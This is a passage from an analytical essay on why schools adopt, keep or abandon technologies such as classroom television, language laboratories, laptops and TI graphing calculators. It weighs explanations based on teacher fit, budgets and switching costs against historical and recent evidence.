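Teachers' refusal was apparently enough to end television in the high schools, but fit doesn't explain why it also dwindled in the elementary schools, where teachers approved of it. Cost may be one reason, since Schramm (1972), in *ITV in American Samoa*, found that spending per pupil was very high because an expensive medium served so few children. Politics may be another, since his letter calls television a "political football". Television dwindled despite good results. Schramm had found that third-graders in two schools on the main island knew about as much English as fifth- and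 sixth-graders on an island without television, although that comparison involved only three schools and the islands may have differed in other ways.

### Computers in Silicon Valley

Cuban's *Oversold and Underused* (2001) examined computers in preschools, kindergartens, high schools and universities in Silicon Valley, where unfamiliarity was an unlikely reason for not using them. Across the country, access had improved from one computer for every 125 students in 1984 to one for every nine in 1995. Yet by the figures Cuban gave in 1996, students who used computers at school spent only one or two hours a week on them, about 5% of teaching time.

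The book showed that teachers used computers much more in their private lives than in their work. In the interview with Jandrić, Cuban attributes this mainly to teachers' role as gatekeepers to the classroom. Officials had imposed machines without attending to teachers' concerns. Teachers lacked relevant software, on-site technical help, and first-hand evidence that computers would raise their pupils' achievement.

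These reasons are more mixed than the general argument suggests. A computer company would agree that schools need better software and technical support, yet Cuban had earlier said that technical assistance and training missed the deeper problem. The lack of evidence that pupils would achieve more fits the view that results decide equally well. To separate the explanations, researchers would need schools that had solved the practical problems. If teachers there still did not use the computers, the organisation of schooling would look like the main obstacle. Peru's laptop programme offers a partial test, because training is only one of the practical problems. More of its teachers had training, yet they used computers in class only a little more than teachers elsewhere.

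*Oversold and Underused* also contained a forecast, that desktop and laptop computers would bring no fundamental change in teaching.

### Reforms that lasted

A record of machines that teachers ignored can't show which ones they would have accepted. In *Why Reform Sometimes Succeeds*, Cohen and Mehta (2017) reviewed American school reforms since the 1830s, focusing particularly on the successes. They counted a reform as successful if it spread quickly to many schools, significantly changed what schools did, opened opportunities for many students and became a lasting part of schooling.

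Successful reforms met a demand. Some solved a problem that teachers already knew they had. Others revealed a problem that teachers had not noticed or could not solve, and offered a remedy they came to believe in. Still others responded to strong public pressure. In every case, teachers also needed tools, materials and practical guidance, or help in using what they already had. The reform also had to be roughly consistent with the values of the teachers, parents and students it affected.

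Age grading is their clearest example. In the mid-nineteenth century, rising enrolments left teachers with crowded classes of many ages, and sorting children by grade made the work manageable. The practice spread quickly in settled areas, but in thinly populated districts without this crowding, one-room schools survived until the mid-twentieth century. This contrast is better evidence than the reform's spread alone, because it shows that the reform stalled where teachers didn't have the problem. Extra-curricular activities went from rare to nearly universal between 1910 and 1930. They helped schools hold adolescents who cared little for academic work, and they didn't require teachers to change how they taught.

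Reforms that demanded much more of teaching usually failed across the system, but some succeeded in what Cohen and Mehta call niches. Advanced Placement and the International Baccalaureate, two demanding programmes for secondary students, operate within American public education, while Montessori schools have mostly developed outside it. A niche recruits teachers and families who want the reform, and builds its own training and materials.

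The few keen users of classroom film were scattered across ordinary schools with no such support, so they were not a niche in this sense. Telesecundaria, with its own schools, printed guides and teachers, comes much closer to being one, although it is enormous. A forecaster who asks only whether a technology will reach most classrooms could miss a niche like this.

Cohen and Mehta derived their conditions from the same history they explain with them, so they have not yet tested the conditions on new cases. They also allow public pressure to replace a need that teachers feel, so their theory gives teachers less power than Cuban's does and gives politics a larger role.

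### Can the view be wrong?

It is easy to find a good or bad fit once the outcome is known. If film had become standard in schools by 1940, a historian could have explained that it suited them perfectly because it kept thirty pupils quiet, in rows and facing the front, and gave the teacher a rest. Unless someone specifies in advance what counts as fit, the view can explain almost any outcome.

Seymour Papert, who helped create Logo, a programming language for children, considered this objection in *Why School Reform Is Impossible*, his review of Tyack and Cuban's book on a century of school reform. He partly defends them. Saying only that schools resist reform would be empty, he argues, but Tyack and Cuban describe a particular way they do so, by absorbing the new thing into existing structures. By Papert's account, the first microcomputers in schools belonged to adventurous teachers who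 used them to cut across subjects. Schools then moved the machines into laboratories and gave computing its own curriculum.

Papert's main complaint was that Tyack and Cuban had wrongly classed computers with film and radio as devices for delivering instruction. In his view, they had shown how schools return to their old state without explaining what keeps them there. Part of his answer was that school subjects match the tools available. The parabola, for example, is on the syllabus because pupils can draw it on squared paper and teachers can easily check the drawing. Papert thought that if children grew up fluent with computers at home, the content and organisation of schooling might shift together, without any official reform. Home computers have since become common and schools still group pupils by age, but he gave no deadline and conceded that his thesis might not be refutable. Holders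 of the fit view need to make claims that evidence could refute.

The spread of classroom devices is a more pressing problem for this view. In 1996 Cuban saw computers following the same pattern as film and radio, with a small group of determined users and a majority who used them casually or not at all. Laptops and tablets are now standard in many American schools, so his description no longer seems adequate.

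One reply is that the machines changed. Hill reports that Liza Loop, who was taking computers into schools in the 1970s, gave the first Apple computer back to its designer because it was slow to load and crashed after 25 minutes. Teachers asking the same questions about reliability and effort would reach different answers for a laptop that starts in seconds. This reply is fair, so forecasters should assess a product as it stands at a given date and be wary of verdicts on "computers" as a category.

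Another reply is that abundance has not changed how teachers judge devices. Cuban writes that they still have to consider how a device helps or hinders a lesson, given the way schools organise instruction. If teachers use laptops for reading, typing and worksheets, schools have absorbed the computer much as Papert described. This may well be true, but it supports the forecast that teachers will use computers without teaching very differently, not the forecast that they will seldom use them. The difference matters for a school's budget, because laptops need replacing every few years even if they are used only for worksheets.

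Researchers could test this view without hindsight by asking a sample of teachers to try a device for a few weeks and rate it on Cuban's questions before schools decide whether to buy it. If fit decides adoption, highly rated devices should reach most teachers without compulsion, while poorly rated devices of similar price should stay with an enthusiastic minority. When an authority imposes a device that teachers rate badly, use should fall soon after teachers can choose again, as it did in the Samoan high schools. Tools that shorten a task teachers already do should spread faster than tools that thirty pupils must operate at once, so AI that drafts worksheets should spread sooner than AI that pupils use themselves.

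The view would be in doubt if teachers chose to make daily use of devices they had rated as troublesome, or left highly rated ones unused. Its predictions about renewal are weaker because a school board can keep paying for software that teachers avoid, and it can withdraw something they like, as elementary teachers in American Samoa found.

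## The view that budgets decide

When nobody will pay for a technology any longer, school boards sometimes withdraw it even though teachers like it. People who hold that budgets decide think this is what usually happens. A government or foundation offers money for a new technology, and schools buy far more of it than they would have at full price. A district that accepts free equipment has shown only that it thinks the equipment is better than nothing. Nobody learns how much a school wants the technology until the money ends and the school has to weigh it against everything else it could fund.

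On this view, an institution can abandon a technology without anyone changing their mind about whether it works. A superintendent can admire a television service and still rank it below teachers' salaries. If this view is right, abandonment should cluster in the years after a subsidy ends, regardless of what evaluators found or teachers thought. The technologies that survive should be those that cost little to keep or are already in the regular budget.

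### Costs that a grant leaves out

*Total cost of ownership* is everything an institution spends on a technology over its life. It includes the purchase price, training and support staff, as well as the warranties, maintenance, repair and scheduled replacement that the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction lists in *Statewide Trends in Student Digital Learning Access* (2026).

North Carolina's public schools reported 1,190,045 pupil devices in 2024–25, about nine in ten of them running Google's Chrome system. A Chromebook typically costs around $250, according to Education Week (2025), so buying that many would cost roughly $300 million. Replacing a quarter of them every year would cost about $74 million annually, and replacing a sixth would cost about $50 million, excluding repairs and teacher training. A one-off equipment grant can cover the initial purchase, but districts have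 to keep paying for replacements, an annual cost they may never have estimated.

Schools still have to pay to replace devices when pupils take care of them. CoSN (2023), an association of school technology leaders, warned that school devices have built-in expiry dates, and that using them after those dates can compromise security and software. A laptop that still works may therefore need replacing. Repairs are harder to budget for, because districts often can't recover the cost from families. In a survey by Education Week, more than a quarter of administrators said their district or school always paid for repairs, whatever the damage.

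### The language laboratory

The language laboratory is the classic American case of a boom built on equipment grants. Pupils sat in separate booths, listened through headphones to recordings of native speakers, and repeated what they heard. Roby, in *Technology in the Service of Foreign Language Learning*, traces the first American version to Washington State College in 1911–12, where students listened to phonographs through networked earphones. The modern laboratory dates from 1946, when tape recorders became available. Its rise coincided with the new audio-lingual method, in which pupils memorised dialogues and drilled sentence patterns aloud before they did much reading.

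Schools were slow to take up the language laboratory until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which funded mathematics, science and foreign languages. Federal matching funds for language laboratories, which required recipients to contribute as well, had reached $76 million by 1963.

| Date | Laboratories in US secondary schools | In colleges and universities |
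|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 64 | 240 |
| 1962 | About 5,000 | 900 |
| 1964 | About 6,000 | No figure |
| Mid-1960s, by an unsourced estimate | 10,000 | 4,000 |

The two columns allow a rough comparison, because the 1958 act gave colleges no money for equipment. Colleges built laboratories with their own funds, and the number they had nearly quadrupled in four years. The number in secondary schools, which could get grants, rose almost eightyfold. This difference exaggerates the effect of the money, because there were far more schools than colleges and they started with almost no laboratories. Still, enthusiasm for languages was evidently enough to produce fast growth, and the grants probably made it much faster.

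Schools did not always buy wisely. In *The Language Laboratory*, a talk to fellow laboratory directors in the late 1960s, Capretz complained of "technological inflation". Schools had paid for recording equipment in every booth, at several times the price of a simpler installation, and pupils then spent their time rewinding tapes and practising their own mistakes. Some schools had bought telephone-style switching systems for groups that came at fixed times, when a few rotary switches would have done. Capretz blamed manufacturers, who made money faster by selling more hardware than by selling better hardware. A subsidy for hardware must have made those sales easier.

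The two main federal programmes provided $91.24 million for equipment in the fiscal year 1968–69 and nothing in 1969–70. Language laboratories had received only part of this money, because the programmes also bought equipment for other subjects. In 1969 the language educator Turner described many of the laboratories as "electronic graveyards". Some stood empty, and in others pupils put on the headphones, turned down the volume and did their history homework.

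### Whether the laboratories taught languages

Meanwhile, evaluators had been getting disappointing results. Raymond Keating compared about 5,000 pupils of French in 21 school districts during 1961–62. He used a questionnaire to each district's language coordinator to identify which schools used laboratories. He grouped the pupils by year of study and IQ and tested their reading, listening and speaking, though only 519 took the speaking test. Laboratory pupils did significantly better on one measure, first-year speaking, while those without laboratories did better in several other comparisons.

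Language teachers were furious. In four rebuttals printed in the *Modern Language Journal* in April 1964, critics pointed out that Keating had not defined a laboratory, recorded how long pupils spent in one, or allowed for differences in the schools' wealth and equipment. These faults are serious because a school that hardly used its laboratory could count the same as one that used it every day, which would tend to hide any benefit. Roby found no published defence of the study, but its findings still reached the people who controlled school budgets. Keating's sponsor, an institute at Columbia University's Teachers College, had sent a five-page preliminary report to administrators across the country, and a newspaper editorial treated the findings as evidence of wasted taxes.

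Two experiments by Lorge in New York City high schools produced results more favorable to the laboratory and showed more about what it took to get a benefit. In the first, an hour a week of supervised laboratory practice replaced one of five class periods. These pupils kept up with the others in reading, vocabulary and grammar, and some year groups did better in fluency or listening. The second experiment varied the equipment and the timetable. Pupils who spent twenty minutes a day in a laboratory with a tape recorder each scored about as well on a standard written test as pupils who never went. Those who had simpler equipment, or who went once a week for an hour, scored worse than both, although all the laboratory groups did better in enunciation than the pupils who never went. Roby notes that a reader could be tempted to conclude from these figures that schools should either equip a laboratory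 fully and use it daily or do without one, though Lorge did not draw that conclusion. If that conclusion is right, a grant that paid for a modest laboratory might have left pupils with worse grammar and vocabulary than no grant at all.

The Pennsylvania Project was larger and better designed. Smith reports in *How Effective the Language Lab?* that it set out in 1965 to assign 104 beginners' classes in French and German to combinations of teaching method and equipment. Some classes used an ordinary tape recorder in the classroom for about ten minutes a day. Others did the same and also spent at least two half-hour periods a week in a laboratory, with or without equipment for pupils to record themselves. Researchers tested 2,171 pupils at the end of the first year and found no significant difference among the three arrangements in listening, reading or speaking, even though the classroom recorder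 was simpler and much cheaper.

The study ran for three more years and found no difference between types of equipment, but by the fourth year only 144 pupils remained, so it could by then have detected only a large difference. Every group used recordings, so the study shows only that the laboratory added nothing measurable to a tape recorder, not that listening to tapes was useless.

Critics objected that nobody had recorded how much time classes spent in the laboratories or made sure that schools maintained them equally well. The project had deliberately left maintenance to the schools, to represent ordinary conditions, and it found serious shortcomings. Its results therefore apply to laboratories as schools typically ran them, which is what a school board would want to know before paying for one. Rebecca Valette, who directed the laboratory at Boston College, argued that the standard listening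 test was unsuitable and favoured the vocabulary in the traditional classes' textbook. Other evidence suggested that the test was too hard for pupils in their first three years, which could have hidden differences between groups. But a separate test of listening discrimination, which Valette had written for the project, also showed no difference between the types of equipment.

### Bad results or lost money

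The dates rule out the simplest version of each explanation. Keating's unfavorable report appeared in 1963, but the number of school laboratories kept rising, to about 6,000 in 1964 and possibly 10,000 soon afterwards. The estimates are too rough to show whether purchases slowed, but the report clearly did not stop schools from buying laboratories while the federal government was paying part of the price.

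The loss of federal money cannot have started the decline either. Capretz reports that sales of audio equipment fell by about 14% in 1967, two years before the grants stopped. Sales may have fallen because most of the schools that wanted a laboratory already had one, but the graveyards Turner described are harder to explain this way. He published his account in the year the money ended and based it on visits to several schools and conversations at five federally funded summer institutes, so teachers had probably been avoiding the booths while grants were still available.

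The Pennsylvania findings reached language teachers at about the same time as the cut, so their effects are hard to separate. The findings probably didn't cause the cut, since disappointing scores in French and German would hardly explain why Congress also stopped buying equipment for other subjects. Capretz thought that both evaluations did damage, but mainly because Keating's report matched what many people already believed and because too many laboratories were visibly "not operating any miracles".

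Most likely, the grants created the boom in purchases and their end stopped it, while disuse had other causes. In *The Evolution of the Language Laboratory*, Stack describes a sudden drop in new installations once federal support ended, along with the loss of the summer institutes that had trained teachers to use the equipment. He also describes work that the grants had never covered. After the excitement of installation, one teacher was usually left to run the laboratory, call for repairs and coax colleagues into using it. Using it gave those colleagues more work, because they had to listen to the tapes and build lessons and tests around them.

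Universities were better at keeping their laboratories running. Stack sent questionnaires to laboratory directors in 1976, and about 40 replied, nearly all from universities. He judged that about 80% of laboratories were carrying on much as before, with ageing but fairly well-maintained equipment, and that only 1% to 5% had decayed. Nearly two-thirds of those surveyed had handed management to non-academic staff, and 72% could do their own repairs. Stack's figures overstate how many laboratories survived, because those that had closed would have had no director to reply. They still show that many institutions kept laboratories for years without the federal grants, and these institutions employed technicians, which few high schools could do.

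### What outlasted federal grants

The language laboratory is a single case in which the money ended amid bad publicity. RAND's Change Agent study examined 293 local projects in 18 states under four federal programmes that gave schools temporary money to start something new, in fields such as bilingual education, career education and reading. From 1973 to 1975, researchers studied projects in the last or next-to-last year of their grants, and from 1975 to 1977 they studied what happened in the two largest programmes after the grants stopped (Berman and McLaughlin, 1978, *Federal Programs Supporting Educational Change*). The projects were new practices of many kinds, so the lessons for machines are indirect.

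Most projects that survived did not become entrenched in daily teaching. For the second phase, Berman, McLaughlin and colleagues (1977), in *Federal Programs Supporting Educational Change*, surveyed 100 continued projects from Title III, a programme for local innovations, and did fieldwork in 18 districts. Most of the continued projects still had a "special" status and a smaller budget. They went on as a formality, or because individual teachers chose to persist. Only a few had become part of the regular work of both the district and the classroom. Because the survey covered only continued projects, it can't show how often projects survived, but McLaughlin writes in *The Rand Change Agent Study Revisited* that districts adopted many innovations, implemented few of them successfully, and continued fewer still in the long run.

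Federal money was essential for starting the projects, but the amount did not predict how they turned out. Expensive projects were no more likely to succeed than cheap ones. The factors that favoured continuation were mostly about people:

- training teachers in the project's own methods and materials, and supporting them afterwards
- a scope broad enough to make teachers put in extra effort and change how they taught
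- a say for teachers in decisions about the project
- leadership from principals and project directors, and teachers' confidence in their own effectiveness

Training had to be specific and continuing. A single session before the project began did little good, and neither did paying teachers to attend.

These findings qualify the budget view without refuting it, because the size of a grant is a separate question from who pays when it ends. RAND's findings on who pays afterward give the view some support. Projects needed active commitment from the superintendent and central office from the outset, because without it the district had no money for them once federal support ended. Officials' earlier choices had therefore helped to cause the shortage. McLaughlin also distinguishes projects that districts started because they saw a need from those they started because money was available. Grant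 competitions attract both kinds, and their applications may look much alike.

The budget view risks being circular, since a district can be said to have "found the money" for anything it keeps. Checking the budget before the grant ends avoids this problem. If the district has already set aside regular money for repairs, staff and replacement, the view predicts that the technology will survive, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

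In 1990, McLaughlin still held that local capacity and will mattered more than federal rules or funding levels, but thought the study had put too much weight on teachers' initial motivation. Its projects had all been voluntary, so it could not show people coming to value something they had first resisted. An example came later, when the federal government stopped requiring districts that received aid for disadvantaged pupils to evaluate their programmes and involve parents in running them. Local educators had objected to both requirements. Parental involvement all but disappeared except in a few districts, but evaluation continued. Some districts kept it up for fear that auditors would return, but most of those with a strong evaluation effort had found it useful. McLaughlin also withdrew the study's pessimism about outside consultants, because later research found that they could be very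 effective when they adapted to local conditions.

A temporary subsidy may therefore give a school time to discover that a practice is worth paying for, rather than just delay the school's refusal to pay. The people who design such grants presumably hope for this.

### After the pandemic money

The largest recent test began in 2020, when Congress started sending schools emergency relief that eventually came to $189.5 billion, according to K-12 Dive. Districts could spend it on many things, and they bought many laptops. Fewer than a third of district leaders told Education Week in August 2019 that every pupil had a school-issued device, and by March 2021, 90% said so. Districts had until 30 September 2024 to commit the last of the money, and CoSN and others warned of a "fiscal cliff" for at least a year before that deadline.

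The relief money also disrupted the usual way of paying for replacements. Districts normally stagger their purchases so that only part of the fleet wears out in any year. Klein (2025) explains in *Most States Won't Keep Funding Pandemic-Era Tech. Is That a Problem?* that districts bought in a hurry during the pandemic, so many of the machines will fail or expire together. *Challenges and Opportunities Ahead for the 'Great Chromebook Refresh'* (THE Journal, 2025) reports that some districts have since begun replacing a portion every year, which spreads the cost but requires them to find money annually.

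Few states plan to keep funding technology programmes that relief money had paid for. In a survey of state education technology leaders reported by Klein, 6% said their state planned to do so, down from 27% a year earlier. The survey had just over 75 responses from 47 states and no question about which programmes would lose funding. It also provides little information about districts, which can use local funds.

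North Carolina's school districts show how a programme can continue while its quality declines. Before the relief money, 16 of the state's 115 districts had a device for every pupil, and now all of them do, according to EdNC's *School districts struggle to replace student digital devices due to funding* (2026). But 88 have no dedicated money for replacements. Many devices are past their expected lifespan and break more often, and some schools have limited or ended take-home use because they have no spares. The state education department has asked the legislature for $152.6 million in recurring funds for a four-year replacement programme.

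National figures show no collapse in device provision so far. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) surveyed 607 district technology leaders between January and March 2026. It found that 88% of districts had one device per pupil in high schools, 90% in middle schools, 84% in grades 3 to 5 and 78% for the youngest pupils. But 38% of districts expected less money for devices, and a respondent from one of them said it was considering carts of shared devices for grades 6 to 12.

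This is evidence against mass abandonment as soon as the grants ended, but it is too early to rule out a later decline. Government Technology gives five to six years as the most common replacement cycle, so laptops bought in 2020 and 2021 fall due between 2025 and 2027, and many districts in the survey would not yet have faced the full bill. They may also pay it because of switching costs, now that lessons and tests depend on the laptops. If budgets decide, the 88 North Carolina districts without replacement money should fall below one device per pupil sooner than the other 27 over the next few years, unless the legislature grants the request. That comparison would need to account for wealth, since the districts with dedicated funds may be richer.

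Software has shown even less sign of a cliff. K-12 Dive, citing figures from LearnPlatform, a company that tracks usage, reports that American districts used an average of 841 different digital tools in 2018–19 and 2,195 the following year. By 2024–25 the average was 2,982, up nearly 9%, according to eSchool News (2025). These figures count the tools that teachers and pupils opened, so a free website may count as much as an expensive licence. A district could cancel several large contracts while its total kept rising.

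Tutoring makes a good comparison because most of its cost is wages, which recur every year. If budgets decide, it should have been among the first programs cut. *How is high-impact tutoring enduring after ESSER?*, from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford group that promotes tutoring, finds only a slight overall decline after the relief money ended. Some districts cut back, while others found ways to continue. Districts evidently have more choice when a grant ends than the word "cliff" implies.

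Keith Krueger, CoSN's chief executive, told EdTech Magazine (2026) that districts can't sustain devices on "one-time grant funding" and must budget for them. Many have started to, but unevenly. In CoSN's survey, about two-thirds of districts had enough staff to install and maintain technology, while 58% had too few to help teachers use it. If RAND's findings on training and staff support still hold, these districts are more likely to keep their laptops than to keep teaching with them in new ways.

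## The view that switching costs decide

American schools mostly used Texas Instruments graphing calculators, which draw the curve of an equation on a small screen, even though there was a cheaper brand. Trotter (2007), in *After Four Decades, Pioneer of Calculator Still Leads K-12 Field*, found Amazon selling a Casio model for $48.99 and the Texas Instruments TI-83 Plus for $98.69. If budgets alone decided, schools would have switched to any cheaper calculator that was equally good.

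People who think switching costs decide the outcome believe that using a product makes it harder to replace. Teachers learn the product, lessons come to depend on it, and records pile up in its format. A rival then has to be enough better or cheaper to justify the work of moving. A technology can therefore last long after it has stopped being the best choice, and an early lead in sales can matter more than later improvements by competitors.

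### How early choices become hard to reverse

The view draws partly on the economics of *increasing returns*, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Brian Arthur modelled this in 1989 with two competing technologies and two kinds of buyer, each preferring a different one. The buyers arrive in random order and at first choose the technology they prefer. But if enough buyers of one kind happen to arrive early, their technology gains a lead large enough to outweigh the other kind's preference, and everyone chooses it from then on. The winner therefore can't be predicted from the merits of the two technologies.

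Paul David's 1985 example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout that most employers had, and employers bought the layout that most typists knew. David thought this had kept out a better keyboard. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the other keyboard's superiority was poor. Their objection applies to schools too, because a product that is hard to leave can still be the best one on the market.

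Switching costs can trap a single buyer even if nobody else uses the product. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace these costs to investments that a buyer would have to repeat with a new seller, such as buying equipment or learning how the product works. Buyers need to learn each product only once, so a teacher who knows two systems can return to the first without relearning it. Other switching costs, such as returning rented equipment, recur with every move.

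Their simplest model shows how these costs affect prices. Suppose two identical suppliers each spend $8 to serve a pupil for a year. A district buys for two years, and switching suppliers in between would cost it $4 a pupil. In the second year, the supplier with the contract can charge just under $12, because a rival's $8 offer would cost the district $12 including the switch. Both suppliers foresee this, so they compete for the first year's contract until the price falls to $4. In general, if the yearly costs of supply are c₁ and c₂ and the switching cost is s, the prices are c₁ − s and then c₂ + s. The district pays $16 a pupil over the two years, the same as it would if switching were free.

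The district received the difference in advance, so an auditor who saw only the second price would wrongly think it was being cheated. But Farrell and Klemperer treat this offset as a special case. Suppliers may spend the money on marketing instead of early discounts, or avoid competing for each other's customers. On balance, they think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. The outcome is also fair only if the buyer who gets the early discount is the one who pays later, which is often not the case in schools.

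### The renewal rule

Suppose that a product is worth v to a buyer over some period and costs p, while a rival product is worth v′ and costs p′. If changing supplier costs s, the buyer does best to stay when

v − p ≥ v′ − p′ − s

The buyer is locked in if this holds only because of s, so that it would choose the rival if it were starting afresh.

A hypothetical school district with 50,000 pupils pays $12 per pupil each year for software. An equally good rival charges $8, so switching would save $200,000 a year, or $600,000 over three years. But the district would have to spend $480,000 retraining 3,000 teachers for four hours each at $40 an hour, plus $120,000 moving its data. That totals $600,000, so the district would only break even after three years. Its current supplier can therefore charge 50% more than the rival and still keep the contract.

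By moving, the district would lose $400,000 over one year but gain $400,000 over five, so an official who expects to leave soon has a reason to renew even when moving would eventually pay off. The result also depends on whose costs are counted. If teachers retrain on days the district already pays them for, the finance office will count only the $120,000 for data and may favour a move that teachers resent.

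The rule is different when the district is deciding whether to do without this kind of software altogether, because the rival's price no longer matters and nobody has to learn a new product. If doing without has no value in itself and leaving costs e, the district should keep the software when v − p ≥ −e. Suppose the district would still have to spend $120,000 to get its records out, which is 80 cents per pupil per year over three years. The software is then worth keeping only if its value is at least $11.20 per pupil per year. The table shows what happens if its value is $10.

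| Choice | Yearly price per pupil | Cost of leaving, per pupil per year | Net value per pupil per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | $12 | None | −$2.00 |
| Change supplier | $8 | $4 | −$2.00 |
| Do without | None | $0.80 | −$0.80 |

A district that compared only the two suppliers would find them equally good and not notice that it would be better off with neither. Retraining costs protect the current supplier from its rival, but not from a school board that decides to stop buying. Conversely, if an examination requires a technology, giving it up may be very difficult even though changing supplier is easy.

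The rule also implies that disuse should weaken lock-in. If hardly any teachers use a product, few would need retraining and there would be little data to move. When a district keeps renewing software that nobody opens, inattention or politics is a more likely reason than switching costs.

### How schools came to depend on Texas Instruments

Texas Instruments, a semiconductor company in Dallas, won the school market for graphing calculators even though its competitors entered the business earlier. According to The Hustle's *Is the era of the $100+ graphing calculator coming to an end?*, Casio had a graphing calculator on sale in 1985 and Sharp in 1986, while Texas Instruments released its first, the TI-81, in 1990. But Texas Instruments had concentrated on schools while its competitors were selling to professionals.

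Exams made it hard to do without a graphing calculator. Montgomery County, a large district in Maryland, has used only Texas Instruments calculators since 1999, when the state's Algebra 1 test began to require a graphing calculator. Its mathematics supervisor, Leah Quinn, told Trotter that she had once taught a class with nine different models and that it "was horrible." The district chose Texas Instruments because the company's calculator was then the easiest for students to use. Eight years later, the district had bought so many, and done so much with them, that Quinn said "we are not going to shift."

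Already owning many calculators of one brand is a better reason to stay with it than it sounds. Calculators wear out a few at a time, so each year's purchases have to match the ones that still work, or teachers will again face a room full of different models. A district that replaces its calculators gradually may never have a year when switching brands is easy.

But exam rules do not explain why schools chose Texas Instruments. The College Board's *AP Exams Calculator Policy*, which covers the Advanced Placement exams, lists dozens of approved handhelds from Casio, Hewlett-Packard and Sharp, although an unnamed source told The Hustle that lobbying by Texas Instruments had essentially limited tests to its own devices. The rules excluded phones, tablets and anything with internet access, which protected handheld calculators as a category but did not protect Texas Instruments from Casio.

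Textbooks were part of that protection. Four large publishers worked with Texas Instruments on supplementary activities, and one smaller publisher, Key Curriculum Press, gave button-by-button instructions for two Texas Instruments models and no guide to any other brand. A spokesman for Harcourt, one of the four, said its supplements covered only Texas Instruments "because they have overwhelming market share in secondary schools." This is an example of increasing returns, since each school that bought the brand gave publishers a reason to write for it, and their books gave other schools a reason to buy it. Teachers could adapt the instructions for a Casio, but they had to work out the keystrokes themselves.

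Texas Instruments also trained teachers at conferences, and it gave grants and lent equipment for teacher institutes in districts that bought its calculators. Casio's managers complained to Trotter that some schools required the Texas Instruments brand and that teachers were reluctant to try calculators other than the ones they had learned on.

The TI-84 Plus cost about $120 when it appeared in 2004 and sold for nearly as much years later, The Hustle reports, although one analyst estimated that it cost only $15 to $20 to make. In 2006 the company's education division made an operating profit of $200 million on revenue of $525 million. The calculator's price did fall after inflation, but electronic components had become far cheaper, and stronger competition would probably have passed more of the saving on to buyers.

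Families often paid for the calculators, so schools had little reason to press for a lower price. "Students and parents don't choose calculators," Barak Orbach, a law professor at the University of Arizona, says in MarketWatch's *The TI-84 Has Ruled Math Classes for Decades*. Teachers and districts got the early bargain in Farrell and Klemperer's model, as free training and lent equipment, while parents paid the high later price. For a school that passes the bill to parents, p and p′ are both close to zero in the renewal rule, so Casio's discount counts for almost nothing and even a small switching cost is enough to keep the school from changing brands.

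Price should matter more when a school spends its own money. Oakland, a New Jersey district with 1,650 pupils, had to provide enough calculators for state tests and chose Casio because it could buy more for the same amount. Montgomery County also bought calculators for its schools and still refused to switch, but with 138,000 pupils it had far more to replace.

### Desmos and the digital SAT

In 2011 Eli Luberoff launched Desmos, a graphing calculator that runs in a web browser. It is free for pupils and teachers, while publishers and testing organisations pay to include it in their products. Loewus (2017) reported in *Will Online Tools Make Texas Instruments’ Graphing Calculators Obsolete?* that Smarter Balanced, whose tests 15 states then used, was paying $460,000 for a three-year contract with Desmos.

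Many teachers were enthusiastic but could not give up the older machines, because the main college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT, allowed only handhelds. Julie Reulbach, an algebra teacher in North Carolina, told Loewus that she could teach more with Desmos, but that her pupils would be at a disadvantage in the exams unless she also trained them on a Texas Instruments calculator. Reulbach belonged to a fellowship that Desmos ran for teachers, so she was not a neutral judge. Still, her account closely fits the definition of lock-in, because she kept using a tool she would not have chosen if she were starting over.

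No teacher or district could remove this obstacle alone, but the College Board, which runs the SAT, could remove it for every candidate at once. It completed the American move to a digital SAT in March 2024, with Desmos built into the testing software. In 2025 it added Desmos to most Advanced Placement exams that use calculators. Statistics was an exception that year, but Desmos' *Assessment Resources & FAQ* now lists it too. The ACT's state and district tests also include Desmos, and Desmos says it partners with most state-level assessments.

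The College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* still allows candidates to bring an approved handheld calculator, use Desmos or do without either. Since August 2025, however, the SAT has excluded calculators that can do symbolic algebra, including some of the most advanced handhelds. Texas Instruments has had to warn customers that the packaging of some models may wrongly describe them as permitted.

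Teachers were still using handheld calculators a year after the digital SAT arrived. EdWeek Research Center's *Calculating Success* surveyed 690 educators in early 2025, including 437 high-school teachers whose pupils used calculators. Of these teachers, 29% used only handhelds in their lessons, 62% used both handheld and online calculators, and 5% used only online ones. Texas Instruments commissioned the survey, so its framing deserves some suspicion, but nearly three-quarters of the teachers said they had changed their classroom graphing tools to match the calculators built into exams, which hardly suits the company.

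Some of these teachers may have been responding to an SAT ban on handhelds that does not exist. About half of the teachers who thought they knew the exam's policy believed there was such a ban. A mistaken belief about an exam can evidently move teachers away from a product as well as keep them with it.

Texas Instruments still leads the market but earns much less from it than it once did. Calculators brought in about 1% of the company's $17.68 billion revenue in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*. Allowing for rounding, that is between $90 million and $265 million, at most about half of the education division's 2006 revenue. The comparison is rough because the division also sold other classroom products. The digital SAT can't be the only cause, because The Hustle had heard of falling calculator sales well before 2024. Giving every pupil a laptop probably contributed to the decline, since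 Desmos is free but schools need devices to run it.

In April 2026 the company launched a faster model, the TI-84 Evo, at a list price of $159.99. By August the retailer Target was selling it for $85.99. In 2014 shops usually charged between $90 and $120 for the basic TI-84, according to an economist's post on Digitopoly. The discount fits the theory, since a supplier should have to cut its price when customers can switch more easily, but one shop's offer just before the school year is weak evidence. New York has changed less than other places because it still expects pupils to have a physical calculator for its Regents exams. A device without internet access also has a new selling point as 39 states move to restrict phones in class.

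### Learning management systems

A learning management system is software that colleges use to distribute course materials, collect assignments and record marks. Colleges pay for these systems themselves, and no exam board requires a particular one, so they are a useful comparison with calculators.

Institutions seldom change supplier. LisTedTECH's *When Do Leaders Retire Their Existing LMS?* covers learning management systems installed since 2008 at more than 3,000 American institutions. After 15 years, 68% still had the system they started with. The average hazard rate was about 2.5% a year, with yearly rates between 1% and 5%.

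Earlier counts suggest somewhat more movement. MindWires' *LMS Market Dynamics* (2016) found 213 new installations in a year among 4,272 American and Canadian institutions, or about 5%. INSEAD quotes figures from the association Educause that imply a similar rate, with 15% of American institutions planning to replace their system within three years. Some of the moves in this period were forced. Blackboard, the largest supplier, had bought two competitors, WebCT and ANGEL, and discontinued their products, so their customers could not renew.

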